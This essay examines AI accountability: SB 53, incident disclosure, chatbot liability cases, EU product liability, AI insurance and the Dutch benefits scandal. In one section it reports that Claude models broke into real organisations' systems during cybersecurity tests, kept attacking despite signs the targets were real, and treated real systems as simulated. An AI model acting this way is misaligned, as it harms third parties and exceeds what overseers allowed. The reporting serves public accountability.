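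Directors may be unable to use a power they formally hold. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, but a board that tried to stop a profitable model might face the same pressure.

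OpenAI's safety committee now has a more direct power than Anthropic's trust. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders find it hard to judge how well such companies govern themselves, because the companies don't have to publish much.

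### What California's SB 53 requires

California has tried to make companies publish more through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which its governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The hospital's supplier would probably be exempt, but the company that built the underlying model might not be.

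| Subject | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, who is responsible and how it handles incidents, and review this every year |
| Transparency report | Before releasing or substantially changing a model, publish its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments |
| Internal use | Send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models its own staff use, normally every three months |
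| Incidents | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens people imminently |
| Whistleblowers | Provide an anonymous channel, tell staff their rights and not punish those who report a serious danger |

Brookings describes the rules on frameworks and incidents, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes those on internal use. A company must also disclose whether an independent third party reviewed its work on catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters (2025), but it doesn't have to hire one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains.

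Legislators softened the bill shortly before they passed it. Among other changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A $1 million fine can't deter such a company by itself, though the publicity might.

Another change exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. This is probably sensible, because a company that risked a fine for every honest mistake would wait until it was certain before telling anyone about a danger.

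A third change removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem may have to rely on other laws. Luskin (2025) praised the secure reporting channel and the duty to post notices of employees' rights, but thought the protections were still inadequate. Directors must normally see the reports made through the channel, and what management did about them, at least once a quarter.

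### SB 53 after a year

The law follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks those claims. In November 2026, a team at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviewed how the approach was working in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). They report that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. They also note that some of the risks it was written for are no longer hypothetical, since AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

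They still treat basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The first year shows that other states will copy such a law, but there is little public evidence yet that it has changed how companies behave.

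Part of the reason is that the incident reports are confidential. The bill exempts them, along with the assessments of internal use, from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more frankly, but it also prevents customers from using the reports.

One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers OpenAI. The report's contributors have valuable expertise, but some now work for companies that the law regulates or for the office that administers it.

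### Does admitting a failure earn trust?

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video.

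The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed the department, but nobody mentioned it to the officials. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, among other things, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation and paid $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

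Anthropic had more opportunity than OpenAI to stay silent about break-ins by its models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching records of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and published them on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

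Anthropic's first account of the incidents was incomplete and too favourable. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave them access. In July it therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged alignment problems too. The company also admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

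In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Closer study showed that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated. One model mostly kept attacking even when researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that its targets were real. METR is now investigating independently, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

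These corrections made Anthropic look worse, which is some evidence that it was trying to be honest. But admitting that a model broke into companies can also advertise the model, because it shows that the model is capable. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that Anthropic wanted to outdo OpenAI.

These two cases differ too much to show that candour benefits a company. Cruise's car had seriously injured a woman, and Cruise needed a permit to operate. Nobody was hurt in Anthropic's incidents, and no regulator could close the company over them. SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report them, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm.

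Experiments outside AI offer slightly better evidence. In 2005 Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people thought a company more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when it responded to someone else's report. In a 2004 study, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them deliberately. When evidence of guilt emerged later, people trusted her more if she had apologised than if she had denied the accusation.

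An organisation could use these results to manage its reputation without making its system safer. It could describe every failure as an honest mistake, disclose it before a journalist does, and gain unjustified trust. The experiments did not test whether people noticed if the organisation had fixed the fault.

Voluntary disclosure is also selective. Only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters. Anthropic published the full record of one break-in, lightly redacted, and withheld the others to protect the victims. The reason is fair, but outsiders have to accept Anthropic's description of the other records unless METR's investigation contradicts it.

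The hospital could limit its discretion by deciding what to publish before it knows the results. On the first of each month, the chief pharmacist, not the press office, would post a notice of how many errors her staff planted, how many the wards caught, and how many harmful errors they found in signed sheets. If the hospital suspended the system, the notice would give the date and reason. If no notice appeared one month, a patients' group could ask the outside director why.

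## What happens to people whom the system harms?

Redress means correcting a decision or compensating the person it harmed. The hospital might tell the public in its monthly notice that two patients went home with harmful errors, but those patients would still need someone to pay for their treatment. Redress also matters to people who have not been harmed, because an organisation that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to prevent them.

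### What mistakes cost the organisation

Any bank can say that its fraud software rarely freezes an innocent customer's account, because the claim costs it nothing. Suppose a bank instead promises €500 for every wrongful freeze, roughly what a customer loses in late fees and missed bills. If the software makes 10,000 decisions a year and 1% are wrongful freezes, the promise costs the bank €50,000 a year. At 10%, it would cost €500,000. As with the supplier's refund clause, only an organisation with a good system would want to make such a promise.

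Suppose the bank could spend €20,000 on a fix that cuts the errors from 100 to 50. Customers would save €25,000, but the bank's saving depends on how many of the harmed customers claim.

| Harmed customers who claim | What the fix saves the bank | Bank's gain or loss after paying for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| All | €25,000 | Gains €5,000 |
| 8 in 10 | €20,000 | Breaks even |
| 5 in 10 | €12,500 | Loses €7,500 |
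| 1 in 10 | €2,500 | Loses €17,500 |

If only one customer in ten makes a claim, the bank has no financial reason to act, even though the fix is worth more to customers than it costs.

Realistically, people may appeal only about one in ten decisions that go against them. The health research organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the treatment refusals that private Medicare insurers in the United States issued in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 81.7% of those appeals. Many of the refusals did not involve AI. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals they did not appeal may have been sounder, but many people who did not appeal would probably have won.

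A court could restore the bank's incentive by making each claim more expensive. If one harmed person in ten makes a claim, the fix prevents five claims a year, so it is worth making only if each claim costs the bank at least €4,000. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 for multiplying damages in this way when wrongdoers often escape liability. But a bank facing €4,000 claims will fight each one harder.

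Paying people without waiting for them to claim may be simpler. The bank usually learns that a freeze was wrong when it unfreezes the account, so it could add the €500 then. Somebody outside the fraud team would have to decide which freezes were wrong, because the team could otherwise save money by admitting fewer mistakes. The bank should also pay for fraud it fails to stop. Otherwise it could avoid wrongful freezes by freezing almost nothing.

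### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known claim over a chatbot's mistake was for less than 900 Canadian dollars. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

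The chatbot's answer was wrong, and it linked to a page on the same website explaining that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline would not refund the difference. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada says it gave Moffatt a $200 coupon, which Moffatt denied accepting.

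Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this and lost money. The airline offered three defences:

- It was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on it.
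- Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.
- Its contract terms protected it. Air Canada did not provide the terms, so Rivers rejected this too.

He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision imply damages of $670.88, so two $10 arithmetic errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

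The principle is sound, but the case is a weak precedent. National Magazine's *Bad chatbot* says small-claims courts probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability. Air Canada also defended itself poorly and gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt had a screenshot and persisted for 15 months without a lawyer. Most people who lose a few hundred dollars would have given up, which is why so few claims reach the organisation in the bank example.

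### What later cases added

In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant, Derek Mobley, to sue the software company Workday for discrimination on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminated, but it suggests that a developer may not always be able to leave responsibility to its customers.

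Courts disagree about how far a warning protects a company. In 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the chatbot could be wrong, and to the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

On 9 June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, a connection found in none of the sources they cited (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements".

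The Munich ruling may be overturned on appeal, but it helps people whom Moffatt's case did not. The publishers had not asked the software anything, so a warning to users could not have protected them. The same is true of a patient whose discharge sheet comes from software that only the nurses have seen.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to show only that a defective product caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

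Suppose the hospital is in the EU and the drafting system leaves a warning out of a discharge sheet. A patient on blood thinners takes an ordinary painkiller and bleeds internally.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, including users' predictable lapses of concentration. The supplier therefore can't escape liability merely by telling nurses to check every draft. The supplier also remains responsible if the system learns dangerous behaviour after the sale.

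**Evidence.** Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results and error reports. The court can protect any trade secrets in that evidence. If the supplier refuses to hand it over, the court must presume that the system was defective.

**Burden of proof.** The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But if the defect is established and typically causes this kind of injury, the court presumes the link. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the directive's introduction, the patient need not explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The supplier can contest each of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that a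 nurse deleted the warning.

The patient can sue the supplier and, if the underlying model was defective, the company that built it. If either is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A company counts as a system's manufacturer if it puts its own brand on somebody else's system, or if it substantially modifies a system and then supplies it. The hospital would not be liable as a manufacturer just for using the system, but it could still be liable for negligent care. The supplier would owe the patient the same amount even if a nurse also missed the error.

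The rules on evidence partly address the complaint that companies expose themselves to lawsuits by being candid. A supplier that keeps quiet about its test results may now have to disclose them in court or have its product presumed defective. The rules encourage openness most where other laws require testing and record-keeping, because a supplier that never ran the tests has less to disclose.

How courts will treat harmful text is also uncertain. The directive covers software but not information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A supplier could argue that a discharge sheet is information too. The better view is probably that the software failed at the task it was sold to do, but no court has yet applied the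 new rules to such a case.

### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover people who have only lost money, or whose only complaint is discrimination or a breach of privacy. Moffatt could not use it, nor could the bank's customers or a job applicant rejected by biased software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Such people have to rely on contract, consumer or anti-discrimination law, where proof may be harder.

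The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for liability rules again in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply doesn't address compensation, because fines under the Act do not go to the people harmed. A new law would still have to settle who pays when several companies contributed to an error, a difficulty that Jahangir (2026) discusses with the Socialist member Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

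The directive also depends on national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, and found no public progress in five countries, including Spain and Greece. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany passed its law in October. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia to the countries that have passed laws, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not passed theirs by late November.

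A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so an injured person in a country that is late in adopting it into national law may have to rely on the old rules for now. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively to fill this gap. National laws will also differ slightly. For example, Germany will generally let companies escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but Finland will not.

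Version 4.2 of the drafting system was in use before 9 December, so the old rules still apply to it. The new rules would apply if an update substantially modified the system. This gives the hospital's lawyers another reason to ask what each update changes.

### How insurers price a new risk

Most organisations pay for liability through insurance. To set a premium, an insurer multiplies the chance of a claim by its average size, then adds its costs and a margin for uncertainty. Car insurers can base these estimates on millions of past accidents, but there are very few past cases for AI, so insurers borrow figures from similar risks such as cyberattacks, imagine what could go wrong, and limit how much they will pay.

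Suppose an average claim against a supplier of hospital software costs €1 million. If an insurer has covered 20 such suppliers for a year without a claim, the chance of a claim could still be as high as 14% a year, so the expected annual loss per supplier could be up to €140,000. After 300 policy years without a claim, the upper bound would fall to about 1%, or €10,000. Until then, good suppliers pay higher premiums because insurers can't tell how good they are.

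Insurers worry even more about many claims at once. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance each year of a €1 million claim, the insurer can expect to pay about €10 million a year, and will rarely pay more than €20 million. If all 1,000 rely on the same AI model, one bad update could cost the insurer €1 billion.

Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The clauses come from Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry. For policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI.

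These exclusions are weak evidence that AI systems are dangerous, since an insurer may avoid a risk just because it can't price it. But they matter to anyone harmed, because an uninsured company may be unable to pay. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are all making businesses pay for their chatbots' errors. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the new kinds of claim under the EU directive. The directive does not require companies to have insurance, though the Commission must report on its availability by December 2030.

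Other insurers offer cover that depends on testing. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and examines each system before guaranteeing it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a system performs much worse than it did when Armilla tested it. The AI Underwriting Company links its insurance to AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents.

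### Does a low premium mean a trustworthy system?

An insurer that has tested a system and will lose money if it fails has a better reason to assess it accurately than a certifier that is paid either way. But a premium reflects the claims an insurer expects to pay, not the harm people suffer. Suppose one supplier's system makes 5 harmful errors per 1,000 sheets, and a tenth of the injured patients claim. Another supplier's system makes 1 per 1,000, but half of the injured patients claim. Both suppliers can expect 0.5 claims per 1,000 sheets, so they might pay the same premium, although the first system harms five times as many people.

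Premiums also vary with the size of the customer, the upper limit on payments and how much the insurer wants the business. A new law that made claims easier would raise premiums even if the software didn't change. The hospital would learn more from the policy than from the premium, because the policy shows what the insurer tested, which harms it excluded and how much it would pay. The hospital could also require the supplier to report if the policy is cancelled or the premium rises sharply after an update.

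Insurers that inspected steam boilers in the nineteenth century helped to make them safer, and insurers might do the same for AI. The more recent example of cyber insurance is less encouraging. In 2021 the British think tank RUSI found that cyber insurance was struggling to deliver the security improvements its supporters had expected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Compensation often comes too late to repair the damage, so people also need a way to correct a wrong decision quickly. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters or as seriously at fault. A parent who made a small mistake, such as leaving out a document, could lose the whole benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some parents lost their homes or jobs.

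From 2013 the authority scored applications for risk with a model trained on past cases. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. An official checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official was not told why those applications had scored highly.

Parents were in an even worse position. Many asked what they had done wrong and got no useful answer, and some who obtained their files found page after page blacked out. They could not disprove an accusation without knowing what it was. A parent who could not find the supposed mistake looked much the same to the authority as one who was hiding something.

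The software was only part of the problem. Human investigators started many of the worst cases by treating every client of a suspect childcare agency as a potential fraudster. The authority also applied the law so harshly that small mistakes had huge consequences, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Much of this would have happened even with a more accurate model. But if the authority had given its reasons, parents could have challenged the investigators' assumptions as well as the model's.

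A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. Taxpayers are paying this compensation, mostly years after officials made the decisions that led to it, so it would have given them little reason to be more careful.

### A review that can change the outcome

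Under EU data protection law, if software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, they can generally contest it and ask for a person to review it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

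Organisations object that explanations help fraudsters avoid detection. That risk can justify withholding some details, such as the exact sum that triggers a check, but not the whole accusation. The Court ruled that a company that claims a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person may see.

A right to human review gives people little protection if the reviewer approves the software's decision without examining it. The table compares what went wrong in the Netherlands with what the bank could do for a customer whose account it has frozen.

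| What a review needs | What happened in the Netherlands | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the person can answer | Many parents never learned what they had done wrong | Name the suspicious payment and the document that would clear it |
| Protection while they wait | Parents lost benefits and faced large debts | Let payments for rent and food go through |
| A reviewer with fresh evidence | Officials knew that the model had flagged a case, but not why | Have the reviewer read the customer's documents before seeing the score |
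| Power to reverse the decision | Officials and courts thought the law left them little choice | Let the reviewer unfreeze the account without asking the fraud team |
| A deadline | Some parents waited years | Unfreeze the account after two working days unless the reviewer gives a written reason |

The bank can test its reviewers with planted cases, as the hospital tests its nurses. The share of decisions that reviewers reverse is harder to interpret. A low figure could mean that the software is accurate, that the reviewers defer to it, or that the people with the best cases have given up.

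Even a good review helps few people if it only corrects the cases of those who complain. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes the accounts of 100 customers. Perhaps 10 will appeal, and a reviewer who gets 80% of those cases right will help 8. But if 60 of the 100 freezes have the same cause, such as the software mistaking transfers from a customer's own savings account for theft, one successful appeal could help all 60, provided the reviewer has to look for the cause and search for similar cases.

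The hospital could do the same when a patient calls the number on a discharge sheet. If a pharmacist confirms that a warning is missing and finds that 12 other sheets lack it too, she should phone those 12 patients that day, without waiting for them to complain.
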